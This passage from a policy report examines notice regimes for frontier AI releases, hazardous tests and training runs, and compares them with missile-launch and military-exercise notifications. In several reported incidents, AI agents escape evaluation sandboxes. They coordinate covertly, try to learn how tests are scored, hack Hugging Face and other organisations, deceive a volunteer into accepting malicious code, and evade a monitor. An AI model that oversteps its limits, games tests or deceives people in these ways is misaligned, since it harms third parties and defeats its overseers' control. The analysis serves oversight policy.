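California also has few ways to check what it receives. The attorney general can seek penalties but has to learn of a violation first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law for making no single regulator responsible for it.

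*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published that November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more sympathetic. It says the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks and let government bodies verify companies' claims, while trusting companies to design their own precautions. A year in, the report still treats basic choices as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are not disinterested.

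The trust in "trust but verify" has therefore started before the verification. In September California passed two laws to set standards for independent AI auditors and create a public registry of them (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations, which are still proposals, for state-set safety standards, independent testing from training through deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

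The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers the law as it is because disclosure leaves developers freer to experiment than fixed technical requirements would. This is an argument against telling companies how to make their models safe, but not against checking whether they filed what the law requires.

### How to detect a missed notice

An outsider trying to catch a missed notice would need a clear threshold for which models are covered, a public log of the notices that recipients received, and an independent record of release dates. No current arrangement offers all three.

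| Arrangement | Can outsiders tell which models count? | Can they see whether notice arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Partly. The threshold is public, but developers often don't publish how much computing they used | Partly. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the dates of the notices |
| US framework of August 2026 | No. The threshold is classified | No |
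| CAISI agreements | No. There is no announced threshold | No. CAISI has given only a total |
| UK AISI agreements | No. There is no announced threshold | Only when the institute, a minister or a company discloses it |
| California transparency reports | Partly, for the same reason as in the EU | Yes. The report is itself public |
| California incident reports | Partly. The definition is public, but many incidents aren't | Not yet |

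Outsiders can easily date the release of a fully public model, because news reports and independent testers record it. But many of the most capable models of 2026 came out in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. If it told the government 30 days before the first date, a log that recorded only the public release would show 43 days' notice. A useful log would therefore need both dates, but the first usually has to come from the developer or one of its partners.

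Promises that apply only above a threshold are harder for outsiders to check. Even with a public log, an outsider who noticed that a model was missing couldn't tell whether its developer had broken a promise or the model hadn't met the threshold. Governments could avoid this problem by logging every new model from the largest developers, whether or not it crossed a threshold. They could also publish their decision about each model some weeks after its release.

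### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons for some of this confidentiality. If the NSA published its hacking threshold, a developer that wanted to avoid review could train a model to score just below it, and attackers would learn which models were worth getting hold of. A notice may also describe a way around a model's safeguards that the developer hasn't fixed yet. SB 53 requires California's agencies to consider trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity before they release incident reports.

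Launch plans are sensitive too. Competitors might hurry their own models in response, and because Anthropic is now a listed company, its launch dates could move its share price. Companies may also be more candid with an agency that keeps their information private, which was a strength of the 2025 testing by CAISI and UK AISI.

These reasons support keeping a notice's contents confidential, along with its timing until the model is released. They are much weaker reasons to hide whether and when a developer gave notice once the model has been out for a month. By then competitors know about the model, and the developer has had time to fix what the testers found. Publishing the record would mostly embarrass companies that skipped the process. Officials might reply that fear of embarrassment would keep some companies from joining a voluntary scheme, but nobody has tested this. An inspector general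 or a legislative committee could instead check a private log and publish only the compliance rate.

The secrecy around the American framework is hardest to justify for its unclassified text. Publishing that text wouldn't reveal the threshold, and it would let companies that officials didn't brief see what they were agreeing to.

### Developers outside the schemes

The leading Chinese laboratories, which mostly release open-weight models, are the main developers absent from nearly all of these arrangements. The EU's notification duty can still apply to them, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. But none of them has to warn the governments most worried about hacking.

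How much an absent developer weakens the others' notice depends on how far behind it is. Let $D$ be the day on which defenders get early access to a new level of hacking ability, and let $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n$ be the days on which each of $n$ developers releases a model at that level. The defenders' real lead time is

$$L = \min(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n) - D$$

Suppose one company gives defenders access on day 0 and releases its model on day 60. If a competitor releases an equally capable model on day 20 without notice, the defenders' lead time falls from 60 days to 20. In the earlier example, where preparing fixes takes 28 days, the share of systems patched in time would drop from 67 per cent to zero. If the competitor needs until day 180 to match the model, the defenders keep all 60 days.

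Even if developers nearly always give notice, that may not be enough when several are about equally advanced. If five developers each give notice 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five do so only 59 per cent of the time.

Chinese open-weight laboratories have so far trailed the developers of closed models, though by less than before. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro with closed models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulations of whole attacks on company networks. The open models did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

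With a gap of that size, notice from a leading American laboratory is still useful even if a Chinese laboratory doesn't take part. The leader's model in effect serves as a warning, giving defenders a few months before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. But defenders then lose the protection of the leader's safeguards. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about \$85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with V4 Pro.

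The estimate covers only hacking, and the testers didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models. The closed models used for comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the biggest jumps UK AISI had seen. The institute cautioned that the gap doesn't predict how quickly open models will match those two.

Absent developers also put commercial pressure on those that take part, because a company that holds a model back for a month loses more if customers can go to a competitor that didn't. This pressure is probably weakest while the absent developers are months behind, and it would grow as they caught up.

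In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is outside the American scheme, gave a kind of notice by announcing that it would release the weights of its Kimi K3 model at the end of the month. Around 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment, which found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Moonshot had no duty to either agency, but its public announcement gave them time to test the model and publish a result about a week before the weights were due out.

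## Notice of hazardous tests and sensitive deployments

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before deciding how to release it, so a model is often at its most dangerous while only the company can use it. For a hacking test, the developer usually switches off the safeguards to see the most the model can do, then gives many copies difficult targets and a long time to attack them. If the barriers between the test and the internet fail, those copies can attack real computers. Most notice rules depend on a release, which may be months away or may never happen.

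### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Two models broke out during the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been working separately. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and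 the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say they noted every important removal.

Hugging Face was the main victim. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of its servers between 11 and 13 July and copied four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. The agents also used accounts on other companies' services, and OpenAI told those companies afterwards.

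OpenAI's published accounts don't mention it warning anyone outside the company before the tests. It sent one relevant notice during them, on 6 July, when it told the maker of some software in the test environment about a flaw that its agents had exploited in June. It restarted its hacking tests the next day, and the agents escaped through a different flaw in the same software.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had told the police but didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI on 20 July, after OpenAI staff followed up an alert about a separate intrusion into their systems and found stolen Hugging Face credentials. By then Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI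 server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public, according to IBTimes UK, which is about a third of the alleged total. Losing control of an agent doesn't mean it successfully attacked anyone, and no court has tested the allegations.

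OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has been open about its investigation (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California is suing under general public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply whether or not a company has released anything. Fifteen states had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office mistakenly describes the company as having "released" the experimental model, an easy error to make because most rules are about releases.

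### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the test environments had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

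UK AISI, whose job includes finding such dangers, also had an incident during testing. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, given to seven models with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

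| Test | Who noticed first | How long until the people affected learned the source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face | 9 days after the break-in began |
| Anthropic, the three incidents disclosed in July | Anthropic, in a later review | Nearly three months or more for the earliest |
| Anthropic, January | Anthropic, in August | At least six months |
| UK AISI, July | A volunteer caught the code, and UK AISI's security team caught the agent | At most 10 days for GitHub, the site the agent used |

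The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, and might never have learned of them if Anthropic hadn't looked for them.

### What earlier notice could have changed

#### A regulator

If OpenAI had notified CAISI a week before the July tests, an honest notice would have described routine tests in a sealed environment, because OpenAI thought the environment was isolated. CAISI would have had no obvious reason to object and no power to stop the tests.

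Notice might have done more if OpenAI had been required to answer specific questions. Asked whether anyone would be watching the agents during the test, OpenAI would have had to say that its system for monitoring models' reasoning didn't cover these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the system, had it covered them, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A regulator could also have asked what had gone wrong in earlier runs. On 27 June a security tool had flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, and the question might have made senior people look at that alert again. But an internal checklist could have included the same questions, so the benefit would come more from answering them than from involving a regulator.

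Government expertise doesn't guarantee a safe test, either. UK AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its own agents had done. The institute's test still allowed open internet access and had no live monitoring designed for it. The institute concluded that it had been too slow to revisit its earlier judgement about internet access.

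#### The likely victims

A warning might have prompted Hugging Face to look for users' credentials that were already exposed online, some of which the agents used. It wouldn't have told the company about the flaws in its servers, because nobody knew about them. But it would have given the company a suspect. Hugging Face's staff spent several days investigating an attacker they couldn't identify. The commercial AI models they tried first refused to help because the evidence looked like an attack, so they switched to an open-weight model that they ran themselves. With a contact at OpenAI, they could have asked on the first day whether a test had escaped and requested access to a model with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI gave them later.

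#### The company's own leaders

Only OpenAI could have stopped the test. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the run could continue. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents using the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand that agents were coordinating through an improvised message board. If the June alert had reached someone with the authority and knowledge to stop the tests, that person would have had 14 days before the Hugging Face breach.

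OpenAI says it briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee during the response, but doesn't mention telling it about the earlier alerts. A board committee meets too rarely to supervise individual tests, but it could set the rules for who must hear about an alert and who can stop a run. OpenAI has since strengthened those rules, and after the most severe alerts it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

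According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, and that OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. If the alert belonged to the most severe class, that was four times the limit.

### Who should be warned?

A country that plans a missile test can warn aircraft and ships because it knows roughly where the missile will fall. An AI developer that thinks its test is isolated has no danger area to announce, and if the isolation fails, any computer on the internet could be at risk.

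The victims in Anthropic's incidents would have been hard to predict. One company happened to share its name with the fictional target in the exercise. Another victim, a security firm, automatically examined software that a model had published. A third lost control of one of its applications after a model had looked through about 9,000 possible targets. Anthropic could have discovered the shared name by searching for it, but the sensible response would then have been to change the name in the exercise rather than warn the company.

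Warning everyone would cost too much for the protection it gave. Suppose a developer warns $n$ organisations, each spends $k$ on reacting, there is a probability $p$ that the test reaches one of them, and the warning saves that organisation $h$. The warning is worthwhile if

$$ph > nk$$

If the probability is 1 per cent and the saving is \$10 million (both invented), the expected benefit is \$100,000. With 9,000 recipients, each could spend only about \$11 before the warning cost more than it saved. If half of the risk fell on 20 well-known platforms and only they were warned, each could spend \$2,500.

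Concentrating notice on a few platforms makes some sense, because agents with a coding problem tend to go where programmers keep code and data. Agents misused Hugging Face in OpenAI's test, GitHub in UK AISI's, and PyPI, a public software library, in one of Anthropic's. The California complaint also cites the software library RubyGems and Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, but it mentions Australian government websites too, which probably nobody would have thought to notify.

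The case for advance notice also depends on how often tests reach real systems. Anthropic's first search found six such cases in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. An organisation warned before every run would soon stop reading the warnings. In UK AISI's test the rate was 10 in 122, or about one in 12, and the institute knew in advance that its agents could reach the internet. Notifying a few platforms is much more reasonable for a test like that.

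### Isolation, a contact and prompt reporting

Isolating tests protects everyone without anyone having to predict who might be harmed. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and UK AISI could have blocked its agents' internet access. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

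Developers are therefore adding other protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to block the internet by default, confirm before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, check that each task is solvable, and stop any run that goes outside its limits. It also asks them to tell the model what it may and may not do, rather than just describe the environment. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

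Each developer could publish a number, staffed throughout its tests, that anyone can call to ask whether strange activity comes from one of them. This would cost little and would help even when nobody has predicted the victim. Developers could also record the internet addresses their tests use so that staff can answer quickly. A number would have helped Hugging Face, which had an OpenAI server name in its evidence, but not Anthropic's victims, who didn't know anything was wrong. The developer also needs to be able to reach the victims, and three days after its first attempts Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations.

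Prompt reporting afterwards has the best record so far. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic responded by stopping all its hacking tests and starting a search of its own records. It found the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. OpenAI's report led fairly directly to other companies learning that someone had broken into their systems. Anthropic could have searched its records at any time in the previous three months or more but hadn't, so the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

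Early reports can be wrong. OpenAI first described its research model as "pre-release", but clarified a week later that it had never intended to release it. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. In a later assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The Decoder reports that METR suggested investigators quickly publish a narrow set of basic facts, since a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Victims mostly need those facts, such as what the agent reached and when.

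### Using an unreleased model inside the company

Companies also use unreleased models for real work, including building the next model. These uses can go wrong in the same ways as tests and can continue for months. During the July tests, OpenAI's agents also gained full control of a group of the company's own research computers. An agent doing ordinary research might have legitimate access to such computers from the start.

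California's SB 53 is the only US rule that regularly gives a government information about internal use, through confidential summaries of large developers' risk assessments. The summaries might not have helped in July. A summary sent on 30 June could have mentioned the 27 June alert, but the staff who handled the alert had decided it didn't justify stopping a test, so they would have had little reason to describe it as a catastrophic risk. Nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell whether a summary has ever changed how a company used a model.

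The reported US limit on employees' access to a model during federal review wouldn't cover a research model that its developer never submits. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was this kind of model.

#### A pause before a model helps build the next one

Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. During the wait, testers could find out how the model behaves before it can introduce errors or worse problems into the next one. A fixed wait would also create a date on which a developer could give notice. Ordinary internal use has no such date, because employees might try a new model one day and rely on it heavily a month later without anyone deciding to deploy it.

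Waiting could slow a company's research considerably. If the company produced a new generation of models every 180 days, a 60-day wait would keep the newest one out of its research for a third of that time, and a 90-day wait for half. A company that waited alone could lose most of a lead of a few months, so it would want proof that its competitors were waiting too. An outsider can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using. Regulators could ask for records of internal use, but a company could dispute which uses count as helping to build a model. Fixing a bug in the training software probably counts, but summarising a meeting about it probably doesn't.

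No rule requires the wait, so its effects are still a matter of argument. The closest real examples are the pauses companies chose after the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were responding to failures that had already happened, not to concerns an outsider had raised after receiving notice.

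### Military and infrastructure use

Notice makes more sense for infrastructure, because the area at risk is usually known. If a power company lets an AI agent control part of its grid, the agent's mistakes will mostly affect the company's customers and neighbours on the grid. The company can tell them when the change will happen and whom to call, and it can have engineers ready to take over by hand. The people warned can also prepare, for example by checking a hospital's backup generator.

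Current US AI rules don't require advance notice of hazardous tests or sensitive deployments. General safety rules, such as those for nuclear plants, can require an operator to consult a regulator before changing a critical system, whether or not the change involves AI. These rules are likely to work better than a separate notice about the model, since the regulator already knows the plant and can refuse the change. If they prevented an accident, it would be hard to attribute that to the notice alone.

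A government already knows about its own military use of AI, but legislators, allies, rivals and sometimes the developer don't. No AI rule described so far entitles them to notice. Even if private notice were common, public evidence of its effect would be hard to find, because a government that warned a rival about an autonomous system might have good reasons to keep the exchange secret.

Agents that escape a test could also create a military problem by accident. The complaint against OpenAI cites incidents involving government websites in Australia, an American ally. A government on worse terms with Washington might not assume that an American company's agents were on its systems by mistake.

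### Notice before large training runs

Some proposals would have developers notify governments before they begin training. Belfield argues that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then someone may have stolen it or used it to cause serious harm. The amount of computing a developer plans to use is one of the few facts available before training, and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

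Large training runs are also relatively easy to regulate. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, each carrying out one or two a year. These runs take months and huge data centres, and a notice would add little to the planning they already need. Belfield would later add a risk assessment, which could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, security and testing. Companies that refused to comply could lose access to the advanced chips they need.

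The July incident strengthens this argument because the trouble began during training. On 12 May, 60 days before the breach of Hugging Face, an agent in a training run left the first message asking other agents for help. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission. A notice sent before release would have come too late for these events, and if OpenAI had not planned a release, there would have been no such notice.

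But a notice giving only the size and date of the run wouldn't have revealed the problem either. OpenAI compares the research model's scale to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size wouldn't have stood out. A safety case would have been more useful, since OpenAI would have had to explain how it kept its agents apart and how it would know if they got out. That explanation might still have sounded convincing in May, before anyone had seen agents get past those controls.

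There is little evidence on whether such notice changes outcomes. The American duty to report planned training runs lasted less than 15 months, and the notices that the European Commission receives under the EU's rule aren't public. That rule may not cover a research model that a company never puts on the market.

Belfield recognises that the size of a training run would become a poor guide to a model's danger if developers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing. While size remains a fair guide, a regulator could check whether companies were giving notice. Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports of how heavily the largest data centres use their chips, which could reveal a large training run that nobody had reported. A hazardous test uses much less computing than a large training run, so the same reports probably wouldn't reveal one.

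## What notice and warning have achieved in conflict

States have notified each other of missile launches since the 1970s, and the laws of war have required armies to warn civilians of attacks since at least 1907, so both practices have a much longer record than notice of AI releases or tests. States give notice so that a test isn't mistaken for an attack, and armies warn civilians so that they can get to safety.

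### Notice of missile launches

A government whose radar detects a missile may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the agreements states have made to prevent a mistake in that decision. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, published the report with British government funding.

The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other in advance about planned missile launches, but only those that would leave the launching country's territory in the direction of the other. They also had to report unexplained missile incidents to each other immediately.

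The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 followed years of dangerous encounters between the Soviet and American navies. In 1968, for example, a Soviet bomber crashed while making very low passes over an American aircraft carrier off Norway. Under the agreement, each country gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft on or over the high seas, using the standard notices that governments issue to pilots and sailors. A notice gives the area and hours to avoid but doesn't have to mention a missile, so it tells a ship's captain enough to stay clear but doesn't tell a government enough if it is worried about an attack.

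Under the most successful agreement, which dates from 1988, the United States and Russia must notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and goes through special centres in Washington and Moscow. It stays valid for four days, so a short postponement needs no new message.

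Alberque and colleagues know of no disruption to the 1988 agreement since it took effect. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. In November 2024 it notified Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. That notice may have reassured the Americans, but it wasn't meant to protect Ukrainians.

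These are the main agreements on missiles and related activities:

| Agreement | What the parties notify | How early | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accident measures, 1971 | Launches that leave national territory towards the other party | In advance, with no set period | Led to the broader 1988 agreement |
| US–Soviet incidents at sea, 1972 | Dangers to ships and aircraft on or over the high seas | Three to five days | The navies have met to review it nearly every year |
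| US–Soviet launches, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours | No reported disruptions |
| US–Soviet strategic exercises, 1989 | One major exercise with heavy bombers a year | At least 14 days | Still in force |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches | No set period | Patchy compliance |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day window | Each side complains of missed notices |
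| Russia–China, 2009 | Space launches, and ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired towards the other party | 24 hours to 30 days | Confidential; extended to 2030 |

Most of these periods last only a few days because the recipient just has to tell its radar operators what to expect and keep ships and aircraft away.

#### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan also agreed not to fire test missiles across their border or land them within 75 km of it. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and it lets either side launch several missiles in one five-day window, which could hide an attack among tests. Senior officials on both sides told Alberque and colleagues that the other had failed to notify some launches.

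In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The agreement didn't help, because India couldn't give advance notice of an accident. India could have called Pakistan on one of their hotlines, but instead it acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate.

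#### Russia and China

Russia wanted an agreement with China because China fires most of its intercontinental missile tests north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The 2009 agreement lists the launch directions that require notice for each country. It also lets each side skip notice for two launches a year that would otherwise require it. An unannounced Chinese launch may therefore be legal, so Moscow can infer less from the absence of a notice than it could under the 1988 agreement.

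#### The Hague Code of Conduct

About 150 countries have signed up to the Hague Code, a voluntary code meant to make launch notices standard worldwide. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not. Even the countries that wrote it have been slow to comply. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States wasn't sending any. The United States started in 2010. The notices are confidential and nobody enforces the code, so Alberque and colleagues couldn't establish whether either country complies now.

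#### China's 2024 test

China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches, possibly because it fears that American intelligence would learn from notices when to watch. But on 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. It told several countries beforehand, reportedly including the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Alberque and colleagues think China probably wanted to avoid criticism of such an unusual launch. They see the advance notice as something to build on, although China promised nothing about future tests.

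#### Why some agreements last

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last when they address a danger both sides recognise, and that agreements between two countries have done better than global ones. Broader and more intrusive schemes often fail. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans would have worked beside Russian staff around the clock, sharing data from both countries' early-warning systems. It never opened because the governments disagreed about missile defence, funding, liability and tax.

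This advice is useful for making an agreement last, but lasting doesn't show that an agreement achieves much. A narrow agreement may last because it demands little of its parties and reveals little. The 1988 agreement covers launches that each country's satellites and radars would probably detect anyway.

### The Norwegian rocket

In the best-known failure, Norway did give notice of its rocket launch. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three research rockets, including a four-stage Black Brant XII carrying equipment to study the northern lights. The letter gave the areas where each stage would fall but not the launch day, which depended on scientific conditions and could be any morning between 15 January and 10 February. The ministry didn't ask for a reply, so it couldn't tell whether the message had reached the people who needed it.

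The rocket was launched on 25 January 1995, 35 days after the letter. Russian computers classified it as a combat missile. Its path resembled that of an American Trident submarine missile, which could have exploded at high altitude to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. According to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, Russia knew about the launch but its radar technicians didn't. The letter may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or officials may have read it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than the hundreds Norway had launched from the same site.

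The Western and Russian accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) disagree about how close this came to war. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. But Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He says Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, and rates the danger at about 3 out of 10. Russian officials had reasons to play up the incident, which reminded the West that Russia was still a nuclear power and helped the missile-defence forces argue against a reorganisation.

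In *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* (PONARS Eurasia, 1997), former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov found that Norway could safely launch another similar rocket because Russia had no automatic system that would launch missiles on a warning alone. He added that advance notice could make such a launch even safer.

Norway notified Russia of another research launch in January 1999. Russian sensors detected the rocket, and this time the military announced that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The notice may have reached the operators, or they may have recognised the rocket after their experience in 1995.

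The 1995 letter was early enough, but it covered a 27-day period and passed through an embassy and at least one ministry. A notice under the 1988 agreement covers four days and goes directly to a centre that handles such notices.

### Notice of military exercises

Troops who gather for an exercise could also be gathering for an invasion. The Vienna Document, which the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe last revised in 2011, therefore requires 42 days' notice of large exercises. When 13,000 troops or more take part, the host has to let other countries send observers. The document is a political commitment, not a treaty. Lehti (2023), in *Use and abuse of international law*, examines how Russia applied it between 2013 and 2019. Together with other accounts, his study shows several ways round the rules:

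- **Reporting too few troops.** Outside estimates put Russia's Zapad exercise in 2013 at up to three times the size it had declared. RUSI's *Zapad-2017*, from a British defence institute, reports that since at least 2009 Russia had always put its exercises below the level that would bring in observers.
- **Moving the exercise.** The Vienna Document covers Europe as far as the Ural Mountains. In 2018 Russia held an exercise with around 300,000 troops farther east, where it had no duty to report them.
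- **Dividing it.** In 2019 Russia declared 128,000 troops outside its Western Military District, and a number just below the observer threshold inside it.
- **Making it a surprise.** Governments sometimes test whether their troops can move without warning. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that they have to notify these snap exercises only when the troops start moving.

Russia combined several of these methods in early 2014. It announced an exercise of 150,000 troops but counted only 38,000 of them under the Vienna Document, because the rest were mostly beyond the Urals. The European part was due to last three days, and Russia would have had to invite observers if it had run longer. *Rehearsals for war*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Russia declared the exercise over but left troops near the Ukrainian border, supposedly for separate exercises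 by each unit. Russia annexed Crimea that March.

Lehti points out that Russia published large troop numbers where it had no duty to report them and small ones where it did. This suggests Russia was trying to keep observers out more than to hide its strength.

The rules also failed to prevent the invasion of 2022. As Russian forces built up near Ukraine in April and December 2021, many countries tried to use the Vienna Document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document* reports that shortly before the invasion, Russian officials denied that their exercise in Belarus exceeded the limits. Russian troops then attacked Ukraine from Belarus and elsewhere.

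In 2023 Russia refused to take part in the Vienna Document's annual exchange of military data, complaining that Bulgaria, France and Poland had not invited its representatives to their bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). Fifty other countries sent their data on time. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, had suggested that Russia make its snap checks more transparent and allow full observation of its major exercises.

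Since 2005, similar rules have required India and China to give each other 15 days' notice of exercises involving 5,000 or more troops near their disputed border. Their soldiers still fought a deadly clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020. Notice can prevent misunderstandings, but it does much less to prevent conflict when the two sides understand each other and disagree.

### Has notice between states prevented a crisis?

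Alberque and colleagues describe their report as the first comprehensive study of launch notices. They assess how long agreements last and, where they can, whether countries comply. Neither they nor Lehti, who writes about the law, estimate how many crises the notices prevented. An averted false alarm usually leaves no public record, and governments keep the notices and how their warning systems reacted secret.

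The benefit is easier to explain than to measure. Suppose a share $a$ of harmless tests come with a notice, and an attacker would send a false notice with probability $b$. When a launch matches a notice, the odds that it is an attack are multiplied by

$$\frac{b}{a}$$

When there is no notice, they are multiplied by

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

If states give notice of 95 per cent of their tests and an attacker would fake a notice 10 per cent of the time (both figures are invented), a notice that matches an observed event cuts the odds that it is an attack to about a tenth of what they were. A missing notice multiplies those odds by 18. If states give notice of only half their tests, a matching notice cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were, and a missing one multiplies them by 1.8.

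When a country reliably sends notices, they are more reassuring, but a lost one is more alarming, so the country has to make sure its notices arrive.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

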